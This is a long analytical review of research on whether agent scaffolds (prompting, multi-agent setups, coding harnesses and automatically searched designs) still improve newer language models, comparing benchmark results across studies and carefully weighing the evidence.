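Microsoft researchers built the Medprompt scaffold in 2023 for medical exam questions. It puts similar questions and their answers in the prompt, has the model write out its reasoning, and takes a majority vote over several runs with the answer options in a different order each time. *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo scored 81.4% on MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, with five examples in the prompt and 90.2% with Medprompt. OpenAI's o1-preview, released less than a year after GPT-4 Turbo, scored 96.0% with a plain prompt. It also led by 98.2% to 92.7% on a Japanese licensing exam held after its training data ended, so memorised questions can't fully explain its higher scores.

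A new model without the scaffold had therefore overtaken an old model with it. This supports Noam Brown's advice against long scaffold projects, but it doesn't show that the scaffold is useless to the new model. Nori and colleagues tested parts of Medprompt on o1-preview. Adding five examples to the prompt significantly lowered its MedQA score, while a more detailed task description helped slightly. Voting helped on every benchmark. Training had replaced the part of the scaffold that made the model reason step by step, but a single run could still make mistakes that other runs didn't.

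Test results have also remained useful in programming. Wang, Sun and colleagues tested AgentCoder, a scaffold in which one agent writes a program, a second writes tests for it, and a third runs the tests and returns any errors for the first to fix. It raised GPT-4o's score on HumanEval from 90.4% with a plain prompt to 96.3%, and o1-mini's from 93.9% to 95.1%. When the researchers kept AgentCoder's prompts but removed the test results and the revisions based on them, the scores fell to 87.8% and 89.6%, below those of the plain prompt. The gain came from running the program, which a model can't do by thinking, and dividing the work into roles contributed nothing by itself.

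The same study also shows how feedback can inflate a scaffold's score. In Java-to-Python translation, LostinTransl raised o1-mini's score from 95.4% to 97.8% by revising failed translations using the same benchmark tests that determined the score. UniTrans, which had the model write its own tests, lowered the score to 90.8%, partly because those tests were often wrong. A matched-budget comparison would also have let the plain model retry against the benchmark's tests, and that model might have gained as much as LostinTransl did.

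### Teams of agents

Sceptics can cite a direct before-and-after comparison for multi-agent systems, which are more elaborate than a prompt. In *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) studied nine multi-agent frameworks on 15 datasets. For three of the frameworks, they took the original developers' published ChatGPT results and repeated the experiments with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The three are MetaGPT, which gives its agents the roles of a software company, such as product manager, architect and engineer; Self-collaboration, which uses an analyst, a coder and a tester; and the debate method of Du and colleagues. Each pair of scores in the table lists the single agent first.

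| Framework and benchmark | ChatGPT (%) | Failures removed | Gemini 2.0 Flash (%) | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, HumanEval | 67.0 → 87.7 | 63% | 90.2 → 93.2 | 31% |
| Self-collaboration, MBPP (short programs) | 52.2 → 68.2 | 33% | 79.6 → 80.8 | 6% |
| Debate, GSM8K | 77 → 85 | 35% | 93.8 → 94.6 | 13% |

The paper reports the first gain as 10.7 points, but the scores it gives are 20.7 points apart. All three gains shrank greatly, both in points and as a share of failures, so the multi-agent systems helped the newer model less. Two of the Gemini gains are small enough that the true effect may be zero. However, the older scores come from separate teams with their own setups, and a simple vote could account for half of the original debate gain.

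Results for individual problems show less of a decline. The single agent and the team either both succeeded or both failed in about 80% of cases. When Gao and colleagues moved from Gemini 1.5 Flash to Gemini 2.0 Flash, both succeeded more often, but the number of problems that only the team solved and the number that only the single agent solved hardly changed. The team's net advantage was therefore roughly stable over that one generation, which is a much shorter step than the one from ChatGPT to Gemini 2.0 Flash.

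Using a team of agents can also make results worse. In one debate about a maths problem, a solver agent found the correct answer, 55. A summarising agent then told the next round only that the solvers disagreed, and the same solver switched to 28. In a programming task, the analyst and tester agents raised so many unusual cases that the coder agent broke a program that had been on the right track. A better model may avoid some of these mistakes, but it also has less need for other agents.

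On AIME, the hardest maths set in the study, teams of agents consistently did better than single agents, but they used 11 times as many output tokens and 220 times as many input tokens. Gao and colleagues did not give the single agents the same token budget, so the lead may be due to the extra computation rather than the teamwork.

### Ten models in two coding scaffolds

Most of these studies compare only two or three models. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined how scaffold gains change across a whole series of models. It began with the public leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. The leaderboard includes results for several scaffolds with the same Claude models. The table shows how many points each scaffold adds to mini-SWE-agent's score, with the share of failures removed in brackets.

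| Scaffold | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 4 Sonnet | Claude 4 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 13.6 (29%) | 5.5 (16%) | not given |
| SWE-agent | 9.6 (20%) | 4.1 (12%) | not given |
| "Tools" | 10.4 (22%) | 7.5 (21%) | 5.6 (17%) |
| *Score of mini-SWE-agent itself* | *52.8%* | *64.9%* | *67.6%* |

All three gains were smaller in points with Claude 4 Sonnet than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The share of failures removed also fell by almost half for OpenHands and SWE-agent, but stayed almost the same for the "Tools" entry. The leaderboard is not a controlled experiment, since different teams submit the entries and may put more work into some than others.

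The researchers then ran their own experiment, testing five Qwen and five DeepSeek models in both mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, a full coding product with many more components. On 300 bugs from a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's advantage fell from 6 percentage points (18 bugs) with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 (8 bugs) with the strongest. Chance could explain this drop, although the gap narrowed gradually across the Qwen series.

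Across the DeepSeek models, OpenCode's advantage over the simple loop rose and then fell. It was very small for R1, larger for V3 and V3.1, and almost gone for V4-Pro, where OpenCode scored 34.3% and the simple loop 33.7%. The researchers suggest that weak models can't use a complex scaffold well, while strong models can manage without one. If so, whether a study finds that scaffolds gain or lose value as models improve depends on the range of model capability it tests.

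Two other benchmarks showed the opposite of the Qwen series result. In ProgramBench, the agent receives a working program without its source code and has to write one that behaves the same way, which can take tens of thousands of lines. In a sample of 70 such tasks, only the newest models, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, consistently did better with OpenCode. In GitTaskBench, where the agent has to work out how to use existing code to reach a goal, OpenCode helped only from Qwen3.6-Max and DeepSeek-V3.1 onwards.

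Across all 200 ProgramBench tasks, OpenCode raised Qwen3.7-Max from 42.9 to 51.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 45.1 to 52.5. Qwen gained 8.8 points on these tasks, which involve writing whole programs, compared with 2.7 on bug fixing. Claude Code, which Anthropic develops alongside its own models, did slightly better with Qwen and DeepSeek, at 52.3 and 52.8, so a good scaffold evidently doesn't have to come from the lab that trained the model.

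*Beyond the Model* offers two explanations for the difference between benchmarks. The first is that fixing a bug follows a fairly standard routine and usually changes a few functions, whereas writing a whole program requires far more organisation. The second is that laboratories have given bug-fixing benchmarks a lot of attention and may have trained their models on similar tasks. In that case, OpenCode's advantage on whole-program tasks might also shrink if laboratories train on those next.

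A third possibility is that current versions of OpenCode suit Qwen3.7-Max better than the older Qwen models, because its developers presumably improve it by watching how recent models behave. In that case, the newest models benefit most partly because the developers have adapted the scaffold to models like them.

### Which parts help a strong model

To find out where the gains come from, the researchers added components to mini-SWE-agent one at a time and tested each version on all 200 ProgramBench tasks. The table gives changes relative to mini-SWE-agent alone, with Qwen3.7-Max first and DeepSeek-V4-Pro second.

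| Added component | Change in score (points) | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| File tools | +4.6 / +3.5 | +8% / +19% |
| Sub-agents designed for this task | +5.9 / +4.5 | +7% / −10% |
| Context compression | −4.9 / −3.9 | −54% / −77% |
| All components together | +7.4 / +6.2 | +16% / +7% |

The file tools let the model read, write, edit and find files through dedicated commands. An agent with a command line can already do all of this, so the tools only made existing abilities easier to use. Even strong models gained about four points from the easier interface. A written to-do list, which mainly organises the model's thinking, brought only small gains.

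The three sub-agents designed for ProgramBench study how the original program behaves, compare its output with the new program's, and check the work before submission. The researchers also tried general sub-agents for the usual stages of a software project, from requirements and architecture to testing and repair, much as MetaGPT divides the work. These general sub-agents lowered both models' scores.

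Context compression shortens the agent's record of its own work when that record grows too long. It cut input tokens by more than half but seems to have discarded requirements and debugging details that the agent needed later. Like many scaffold parts, compression compensates for a limitation of the model, in this case how much text it can handle, and it can hurt performance once that limitation eases.

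Judging from the logs, the better components may have worked by correcting how often agents ran the original program before writing their own. In the plain loop, agents tended to run it far too often or hardly at all. When the target was jq, a tool for processing data files, the plain agent ran it 133 times without covering its main functions, and its version passed 25% of the tests. With all the components, the agent ran it 43 times and passed 68%. For a calendar program, runs rose from 3 to 45 with the components, and the share of tests passed rose from 62% to 75%.

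These component results may be somewhat optimistic. The researchers designed the three specialised sub-agents for ProgramBench and measured them on its full set of tasks, so the gains may not carry over to other work.

They also ran every model in non-thinking mode, which switches off its long private reasoning, so the experiment leaves out the ability that sceptics expect to replace scaffolds. (DeepSeek-R1 seems to have reasoned anyway, since it wrote about 17 times as much per bug as V3 did in the plain loop.) With reasoning switched on, a model might plan its test runs well without help, or it might make even better use of the tools.

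### Large gaps within one model

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, set out to test the sceptics' prediction directly. Before collecting any data, Starace publicly registered the hypothesis that scaffolds would matter less to more capable models. The experiment put five models in three scaffolds and gave each combination three attempts at 139 questions from GAIA, the general-assistant benchmark:

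- In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using tools in a simple loop.
- In planner-actor-rater, one role splits up the task, another carries out the parts, and a third checks progress and asks for revisions.
- In planner-then-executor, the model writes a complete plan without tools, then starts afresh with the plan and carries it out.

On the easier questions, the prediction held within the Claude family. The gap between the best and the worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7, the strongest. On the harder questions, the gap was 26 points for Haiku, 22 for Sonnet and 28 for Opus. The strongest Qwen model showed a similar pattern, gaining little on bug fixing and a lot on ProgramBench.

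The 28-point figure leaves out runs that failed because of a software error affecting Anthropic's models. If those runs count as wrong answers, the gap for Opus is 14 points. The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. With Opus, both of the others scored well above ReAct on the hard questions, so better tools could explain much of the gap.

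The comparison is cleaner for Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the software error did not affect it and two of its scaffolds had identical tools. On the harder questions, it scored 86.0% with planner-then-executor and 75.2% with planner-actor-rater, a difference of almost 11 points, though the margins of error overlap. For GPT-5.5, the gap between the best and worst of the three scaffolds was only 6 points.

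Starace planned to let the models reason at length but turned this off to control costs. Both studies in which stronger models gained most from scaffolds therefore limited the models' reasoning, so neither can show whether the pattern holds when models reason as they normally would.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) fills part of this gap because it includes reasoning-trained models such as o3 and GPT-5. It covers 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. A specialised scaffold beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. Raising a model's reasoning effort was not a dependable alternative, since it left accuracy the same or lower in 21 of 36 comparisons.

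A scaffold's high score can also be misleading. Kapoor and colleagues had to discard a scaffold from the official code of TAU-bench, a customer service benchmark, after finding that the scaffold's worked examples included test questions.

### What the baseline already includes

Gundlach and colleagues used an expanded version of the leaderboard's data, with 18 models. After adjusting for price and benchmark, they found that the choice of scaffold explained more of the remaining variation in scores than the choice of model. But all 18 models were among the best available when they came out, and a wider range would presumably have made the choice of model explain more. The researchers also warn that they measured the scaffolds against a single general-purpose one. Many would have looked far better against a baseline without tools.

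Much of the disagreement between studies comes from their use of different baselines. Comparing a scaffold with a model that is given only the question measures the combined effect of the scaffold's tools, feedback and extra attempts. Mini-SWE-agent already has a command line, so a comparison with it measures only what the scaffold adds beyond that. The gap should be smaller still between two finished products with similar tools.

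*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev) makes this last kind of comparison. It tests two recent open models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in Goose, OpenCode and the OpenHands software kit on 50 command-line tasks. For each model, success rates differed between scaffolds by 0 to 8 points, and only the largest difference was clearly more than chance. With 50 tasks, the study could easily have missed a real difference of five points. It also didn't test the models in a bare loop, so it doesn't show whether any of the three scaffolds helped.

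Comparing scaffolds against a modern baseline can also hide how much scaffolding a model still uses. A stronger model that does as well in mini-SWE-agent as in OpenCode no longer needs OpenCode's extra parts, but it still needs the simple loop that runs its commands.

### Differences in cost

Scaffolds with similar scores can use very different numbers of tokens. Vats and Golev found that tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Each scaffold also tended to have its own pattern of inefficiency, which appeared with both models. OpenCode, for example, often got stuck in idle loops until time ran out.

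Gundlach and colleagues report that, in the most extreme cases, switching from the general-purpose scaffold to a specialised one gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. They estimate that better models and methods cut the price of a given level of performance about tenfold a year, so such a switch cuts the price as much as roughly two years of progress. But in Kapoor and colleagues' comparisons, the general-purpose scaffold was cheaper in 20 of 24 cases.

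Some published cost comparisons change both the scaffold and the model. On a web-browsing benchmark, Kapoor and colleagues compare two runs that scored within two points of each other, one costing $171 and the other $1,577. The cheaper run used GPT-5 in a scaffold called SeeAct and the other used Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use, so the ninefold difference reflects each company's prices and how many tokens its model uses, as well as the scaffold. The better scaffold also depended on the model, since Claude models did better in Browser-Use and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct.

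More structured scaffolds can cost less than simple ones. In Starace's experiment, the simple ReAct loop made an average of 22 tool calls per attempt on the harder questions, compared with 9 for planner-actor-rater and 6 for planner-then-executor. It also wrote more text and took longer. Gemini 3.1 Pro with planner-then-executor had the highest accuracy on those questions and the lowest cost per correct answer, at 23 cents.

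OpenCode had opposite effects on token use for the two strongest models in *Beyond the Model*. On SWE-bench Pro, it roughly doubled Qwen3.7-Max's input tokens per bug compared with a simple loop, and raised its score by 2.7 points. It raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score by only 0.6 points, but cut input tokens per bug from 1.86 million to 1.18 million and output tokens by 44%. Dividing by the success rate gives about 3.4 million input tokens per solved bug for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenCode and 5.5 million in the simple loop. A search that scored scaffolds only on accuracy would rate the two almost equally for this model, although OpenCode uses nearly 40% fewer input tokens per solved bug.

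## Do designs found with older models still help newer ones?

Researchers can test this directly by running a search with one model and then using the resulting design, unchanged, with a different model. Searched designs have often still helped after the switch, but usually less than before, and in the largest test the average gain was close to zero. The remaining gain can also depend on trying several old designs on the new model and keeping the best one. Few experiments have moved a design to a clearly stronger model, and even fewer to one that was allowed to reason at length.

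### Three agents found with GPT-3.5

Hu and colleagues ran the earliest test in 2024. They first searched for agent designs that could solve small grid puzzles, using GPT-3.5 to run the agents. The puzzles come from a set called ARC, in which a few pairs of grids illustrate a rule and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. The agents answered by writing a program that transforms the grid. When the search was done, the researchers took the three agents it found with the best test scores and ran them unchanged with Claude Haiku, GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet.

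The table shows percentage accuracy on 60 test puzzles, each attempted five times. The last two rows are differences calculated from the scores. The hand-made designs in those rows also include debate and a method that collects diverse answers.

| Agent | GPT-3.5 | Claude Haiku | GPT-4 | Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 6.0 | 4.3 | 17.7 | 25.3 |
| Self-consistency | 8.0 | 5.3 | 19.7 | 26.3 |
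| Self-refinement | 6.7 | 6.3 | 23.0 | 39.3 |
| Searched, first on GPT-3.5 | 13.7 | 5.0 | 30.0 | 38.7 |
| Searched, second on GPT-3.5 | 13.3 | 8.3 | 32.3 | 39.7 |
| Searched, third on GPT-3.5 | 12.7 | 9.7 | 37.0 | 48.3 |
| *Best searched minus best hand-made* | 5.7 | 3.4 | 14.0 | 9.0 |
| *First on GPT-3.5 minus best hand-made* | 5.7 | −1.3 | 7.0 | −0.6 |

Hu and colleagues concluded that the agents found by search consistently beat hand-made ones on models other than GPT-3.5. All three did so on GPT-4, but only one had a clear lead on Claude Sonnet. There, the agent that had scored highest on GPT-3.5 did slightly worse than self-refinement, a hand-made design from 2023.

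The nine-point lead on Sonnet therefore depends on choosing again among the old agents. It belongs to the agent that came third on GPT-3.5, so a user who had kept only the winner of the search would have missed it. Choosing again by running three old agents five times each on the 20 validation puzzles takes only 300 attempts, while the 25 rounds of the search took at least 2,500.

The hand-made designs also do better when the choice among them is made again for a newer model. Self-consistency was the best of them on GPT-3.5, but self-refinement was far better on Sonnet. If a user had picked one searched and one hand-made design on GPT-3.5 and kept both, the searched design would have led by 10.3 points on GPT-4 and 12.4 on Sonnet. The same scores can therefore show a large lasting gain or none, depending on which kind of design is chosen again for the newer model.

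These results all come from 60 puzzles. On GPT-3.5, the three searched agents scored within one point of each other, with margins of error of almost four points, so their order there was close to arbitrary. On Sonnet, the gap between the first-placed agent and self-refinement is about two attempts in 300. The nine-point lead is also uncertain because the margins of error overlap, but they don't overlap for the 14-point lead on GPT-4. Hu and colleagues had also picked the three agents by their scores on these same 60 puzzles, which makes the agents look somewhat better than they are.

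The old designs had a larger advantage over plain chain of thought on Sonnet, the stronger model, than on GPT-3.5. The searched agent that ranked first on GPT-3.5 beat chain of thought by 7.7 points on GPT-3.5 and by 13.4 on Sonnet. But the gain from self-refinement, a much simpler scaffold, rose from 0.7 points to 14.0, so it caught up with the searched agent.

Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 needed elaborate feedback, such as comments from several simulated experts, because it was poor at judging and revising its answers. Stronger models did better with simpler feedback and more rounds of revision. If that explanation is right, Sonnet no longer needed the elaborate feedback but still gained from revising its work. A comparison of three agents that differ in many ways can't establish this. The search also scored agents only on accuracy, so some of their advantage over chain of thought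 may come from extra model calls.

### Later moves between models

Some designs found by search contain little that could go out of date. In *Weak-for-Strong*, Nie, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write scaffolds for GPT-4o-mini, then ran those scaffolds with other models. They report that the designs transferred well.

The designs suggest why, since neither contains anything specific to GPT-4o-mini. For GSM-Hard, a set of word problems with large numbers, the executor writes five Python programs, the scaffold runs them, and the most common result becomes the answer. For harder competition problems, the design is just self-consistency with five samples. The GSM-Hard design scored 76.6%, compared with 39.5% for chain of thought, and much of that gain presumably comes from letting Python do the arithmetic. Such designs should carry over about as well as running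 code and taking votes do in general, so their success is weak evidence that search finds lasting improvements that people would miss.

Scaffolds for software work have more parts that could suit one model but not another. In *Harness Compass*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) searched for a scaffold with GPT-5.4 on 50 bugs from SWE-bench Verified and kept the other 450 for testing. The search started from a bare command-line loop. To discourage overfitting, the researchers banned any edit that named a particular task, a particular test, or a private function of the project under repair. The designer also had to discard any edit that would not help with an unfamiliar software library. The researchers then froze the scaffold and ran it with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

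| Tasks | GPT-5.4, bare loop (%) | GPT-5.4, searched (%) | Sonnet 4.6, bare loop (%) | Sonnet 4.6, searched (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 search tasks | 54.0 | 66.0 | 68.0 | 76.0 |
| 450 held-out tasks | 51.6 | 60.4 | 70.2 | 73.6 |

On the held-out tasks, the gain fell from 8.8 points with GPT-5.4 to 3.4 with Sonnet. The share of failures removed also fell, from 18% to 11%, so Sonnet's higher starting score explains only part of the drop. The 3.4-point gain is about 15 bugs out of 450, and some of it may be due to chance.

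Sonnet gained more, 8 points, on the 50 tasks used in the search, although the search did not use Sonnet. Perhaps some edits suited those tasks despite the rule, and would have helped any model with them. Eight points is only four bugs here, so the difference may also be luck. Still, it is a reason to test a design on new tasks as well as when moving it to a new model, which the ARC experiment did not do.

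Zhang and colleagues see the result as evidence that their search found reusable engineering improvements rather than fixes for one model. Some of the improvements evidently are reusable. It is unclear whether the rule against task-specific edits made them so, because the experiment transferred only the scaffold from the complete method and not one found under looser rules. Zhang and colleagues also did not run a search with Sonnet itself, which would have shown how much more Sonnet could have gained.

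In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a scaffold separately on new tasks and with a new model. Their agents spend hours improving a program or a machine-learning model, and an automatic checker scores the result from 0 to 1. They used Claude Opus 4.8 to revise the scaffold around Meituan's LongCat-2.0. The search ran for only four rounds, on three tasks that involved making computer systems faster.

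The resulting scaffold added a few standing instructions and some hooks, which are small programs that run at set points. The instructions were to work out what the checker rewards, to try a larger change when progress stalls, and to restore the best version before finishing. None of this mentions LongCat-2.0 or a particular task. The average score over three runs rose as follows:

- by 0.12 for LongCat-2.0 on the three search tasks
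- by 0.06 for LongCat-2.0 on other system-optimisation tasks
- by 0.03 for GPT-5.5 on system-optimisation tasks
- by no clear amount on unrelated kinds of task.

About two-thirds of the fall from 0.12 to 0.03 came with the move to new tasks, while the model was still LongCat-2.0. Changing the model then roughly halved the remaining gain. With three runs per task, a gain of 0.03 may not be real. For comparison, GPT-5.5 gained 0.019 across all 36 tasks in the study when Li and colleagues moved it from Claude Code to Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent.

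GPT-5.5 may also have needed the advice on escaping plateaus less because it already kept improving in the original scaffold. Li and colleagues found that, across all tasks in that scaffold, GPT-5.5 achieved 46.9% of the improvement still possible after its first scored attempt, compared with 28.7% for LongCat-2.0.

### Ten scaffolds and two new executors

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these transfer tests in *VERSE*. They first searched with an executor that they identify only as the small model of a commercial family. Each search ran for six rounds on 110 software issues from SWE-rebench, a regularly updated collection, and used 50 more issues to select the best scaffold.

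This produced ten scaffolds. Four came from the published search methods Meta-Harness, AHE, Self-Harness and HarnessX. Four more came from the same methods with added tools that let the designer test a draft edit before submitting it. The other two came from the full VERSE method and one other method, both of which also have the designer revise its own instructions and tools.

Wang and colleagues froze all ten scaffolds and ran them with Qwen3-Coder-480B and DeepSeek V3.2 on 108 newer issues. They then let each search continue for two more rounds with the new executor. The table shows results for six of the ten, in percentage points above or below the simple scaffold that every search started from. That scaffold solved 28.7% of the issues with the small model, 13.9% with Qwen and 28.1% with DeepSeek.

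| Source of scaffold | Small model | Qwen, unchanged | Qwen, two more rounds | DeepSeek, unchanged | DeepSeek, two more rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | +1.5 | −0.3 | +3.4 | −1.2 | −5.2 |
| AHE | +0.6 | −1.9 | −4.0 | −3.7 | −2.2 |
| Self-Harness | +2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −3.4 | −2.2 |
| HarnessX | +2.2 | +2.2 | +9.0 | −3.4 | +3.1 |
| HarnessX with testing tools | +3.7 | +7.1 | +8.6 | +0.9 | +4.9 |
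| Full VERSE | +4.3 | −1.2 | +4.9 | +0.6 | −0.9 |

Wang and colleagues report that the unchanged scaffolds had an average effect close to zero. With DeepSeek V3.2, the ten scaffolds averaged 1.6 points below the starting scaffold, and only two beat it. With Qwen, the average was slightly positive, mostly because the HarnessX scaffold with testing tools raised the score from 13.9% to 21.0%. Even the full VERSE scaffold, which gained the most of the six in the table on the small model, scored below the starting scaffold with Qwen.

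This is limited evidence of decay, because most of the scaffolds had added only one to four points to the small model's own score. Repeated evaluations of the same scaffold had standard errors of up to about three points, so several of the smaller gains and losses in the table could be noise. The test is fairly good evidence that small gains from these searches don't carry over reliably, but we can't infer from it what would happen to a design that had added twenty points.

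Wang and colleagues ran separate searches for Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and the results were similar. When moved to Qwen, the ten scaffolds averaged 28.1%, compared with 30.0% for the starting scaffold. With DeepSeek, most scored close to or below the starting scaffold's 35.2%. Here too, there was little gain to lose, since the scaffolds had added at most about four points to the small model's score.

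Scaffolds found with the full VERSE method held up better when the programming language changed than when the model changed. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues kept the same executor, Qwen3.8-27B, and tested scaffolds found on Python issues on newer issues in five languages. The four scaffolds from the full method beat the starting scaffold by 2.8 to 10.3 points. Those from the published methods alone beat it by less than two points or scored below it, so they transferred poorly even with the same model.

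### Why one scaffold carried over

To find out why the HarnessX scaffold with testing tools helped Qwen so much, Wang and colleagues compared its runs on all 108 issues with those in the starting scaffold. It consisted of a very short prompt and a file of hooks with three functions:

- an editing tool, which receives the new text directly as part of a tool call
- reminders that grow more insistent if the agent has not yet edited a file or run the tests
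- fixes for two common errors in the computing environment.

The editing tool mattered most. In the starting scaffold, Qwen changed files by typing long commands that contained the new text. The command line gives quotation marks and some other symbols a special meaning, and program code is full of these symbols, so one misplaced mark can break the whole command. With the new scaffold, Qwen used the editing tool on every issue and solved eight that it had previously failed. In all eight, the original attempt had failed because a quoting error kept the repair from reaching the file.

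The full VERSE scaffold, by contrast, consisted of corrections for the small model's habits, which didn't help Qwen. Wang and colleagues therefore propose that repairs transfer when they fix tool errors common to many models rather than one model's habits. Terminal-Bench provides a partial test of this explanation. The agent there issues one command per turn and doesn't send its edits through the quoting system, so an editing tool has no quoting errors to prevent, and no scaffold produced a gain comparable to the one on SWE-rebench.

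The records are strong evidence of how this one scaffold worked, but weaker evidence of why most of the others failed. The rule also needs qualifying, because the same scaffold added only 0.9 points with DeepSeek. A repair presumably helps a new model only as far as it still makes the error, however common that error is among other models. An editing tool could therefore help today's models but not a later one that never misquotes a command. There is no sign of this yet, since dedicated file tools still gave strong models about four points in *Beyond the Model*.

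Li and colleagues found that the benefit of written lessons, which an agent can carry in its scaffold as memory, also depended on the model receiving them. Each model wrote down what had worked and failed in its best attempt at one task, then used the notes on other tasks of the same kind. Two models also exchanged notes. GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two, gained 0.040 on average from its own notes but lost that benefit when it used LongCat-2.0's instead, and LongCat-2.0 gained nothing from GLM-5.2's. Advice from a stronger model apparently doesn't help a weaker one if it doesn't address the weaker model's mistakes.

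Notes like these come from one attempt, without a search over alternatives, so they are only roughly comparable. Still, the results agree with those of the scaffold tests. The designs that carried over best mostly run code or give the model a better way to edit. Designs made of advice have had more mixed results. The instructions for LongCat-2.0 were general enough to help GPT-5.5 a little, but the corrections for the small model's behaviour didn't help Qwen.

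### What two more rounds of search recovered

An old design that no longer fits may still be a good place to start. Adapting it for two rounds should take much less work than repeating the original search, which was three times as long. In *VERSE*, adapting the old design worked with one new model but not the other.

With Qwen on SWE-rebench, the ten scaffolds averaged 3.5 points above the starting scaffold after two more rounds, and seven of them beat it. With DeepSeek V3.2, they still averaged 1.4 points below it, almost the same gap as before the adaptation, and only the two HarnessX scaffolds beat it. On Terminal-Bench, the averages after two rounds were 1.3 points below the starting scaffold with Qwen and 0.4 above it with DeepSeek.

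More search could also lower the score. With Qwen, the AHE scaffold rose from 12.0% without adaptation to 18.5% after one round, then fell to 9.9% after the second. A user would therefore need a separate set of tasks to decide whether to keep one of these versions or return to the simple scaffold.

Wang and colleagues think developers who switch models could reasonably keep the result of an earlier search and adapt it briefly instead of starting over. They note that, on both models, the best adapted scaffold beat the best one from a fresh two-round search. That comparison is biased towards adaptation, because the best of ten adapted scaffolds will tend to score higher than the best of only two fresh ones.

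Wang and colleagues ran two of the methods from both the old scaffold and the simple one, so the two starting points can be compared directly. After two rounds, the full VERSE method with Qwen scored 18.8% from the old scaffold and 12.7% from the simple one, while with DeepSeek it scored 27.2% and 23.1%, respectively. The other self-revising method scored higher from the old scaffold with DeepSeek (26.2% against 24.4%) but lower with Qwen (15.4% against 17.9%). The old scaffold was the better starting point in three of the four cases, based on a single run each.

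All four DeepSeek results in this comparison are below the 28.1% that DeepSeek reached with the simple scaffold and no search. The old designs may therefore have transferred poorly to DeepSeek partly because these searches could do little to improve its results, in which case the poor transfer would not mean that the designs had gone out of date.

### Stronger models, and models that reason

Moving a design to a new model can test different things, depending on how the two models compare. If they are about equally capable, a failed transfer suggests that the scaffold was fitted to one model's habits. Absorption, where the new model already does what the scaffold was built to add, is a likely explanation only when the new model is better at the task. If the new model was also trained to reason, the parts of the scaffold that make a model plan or check its work are the most likely to become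 unnecessary.

The table sorts the 2026 tests by how the new model compares with the old one in the simple scaffold. Gains are in points out of 100. The *VERSE* gains are averages over all ten of its scaffolds on SWE-rebench. For Li and colleagues, the baseline scores cover all 36 tasks, but the gains cover only the system-optimisation tasks not used in the search.

| Searched with → moved to | Old model's baseline | New model's baseline | Gain with old model | Gain with new model |
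|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model → Qwen3-Coder-480B (Wang and colleagues) | 28.7 | 13.9 | about 3 | about 1 |
| Small model → DeepSeek V3.2 (Wang and colleagues) | 28.7 | 28.1 | about 3 | −1.6 |
| LongCat-2.0 → GPT-5.5 (Li and colleagues) | 57.2 | 66.3 | 6 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 → Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Zhang and colleagues) | 51.6 | 70.2 | 8.8 | 3.4 |

The largest test provides almost no evidence about absorption, because neither of its new executors was stronger than the small model when run in the simple scaffold, and Qwen was much weaker. The test's average result is evidence that scaffolds can fit one model too closely. That would make them fail on a stronger model too, but not for the reason sceptics usually give.

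In both of the table's moves to a stronger model, the design still produced a gain, but it was roughly half its former size or less. The stronger models may have partly absorbed the designs' benefits, or the designs may fit them less well, because GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 come from different companies than the models used in the searches. A search with the new model could help distinguish these explanations. If it found a much larger gain than the old design gave, the old design was a poor fit, and if it found little more, there was probably less left to fix.

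Developers often replace a model with its successor from the same company. Only one move described here, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in 2024, was of this kind. It was also the most successful, with all three agents found by search scoring at least seven points higher than every hand-made design. Models from one company may make similar mistakes, so that fixes for one also help the next. However, GPT-4 also designed the agents in that search, and it may have written scaffolds that suited itself.

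There is even less evidence on reasoning-trained models. None of the four models in the 2024 test was one, and Nie and colleagues list the absence of OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as a limitation of their work. Zhang and colleagues turned off long reasoning in both models because, they explain, it would also improve performance and could mask the gains from the scaffold. But people using newer models would normally leave reasoning on, so they need to know whether those gains remain when it is.

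The remaining move was to GPT-5.5, which belongs to a line of reasoning-trained models and was clearly stronger than LongCat-2.0. The 0.03 gain on GPT-5.5 fits the view that an old design keeps a little of its value, but one small gain isn't enough to separate the effect of reasoning from the other differences between the two models. A more informative experiment would run the same frozen scaffold on one model with reasoning switched on and then off, and give the simple scaffold the same computation each time.

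## Do new searches on current models beat simply sampling more answers?

Instead of running a new design search on a current model, developers can have the model attempt each task several times and keep the most common or most promising answer. In most comparisons on recent models, repeated attempts have matched or beaten searched designs, often for less money. The clearest exceptions are very hard mathematics and long, unfamiliar games. A few recent searches have also produced designs that gain roughly two to five points on new tasks, but their developers did not compare them with repeated attempts.

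### What an equal budget means

As with debate, part of a searched design's gain may come from its extra model calls. GPT-5, for example, solved 29.9% of one set of very hard maths problems with a single answer and 33.9% with a majority vote over five answers, so a design that makes five calls has to beat 33.9%.

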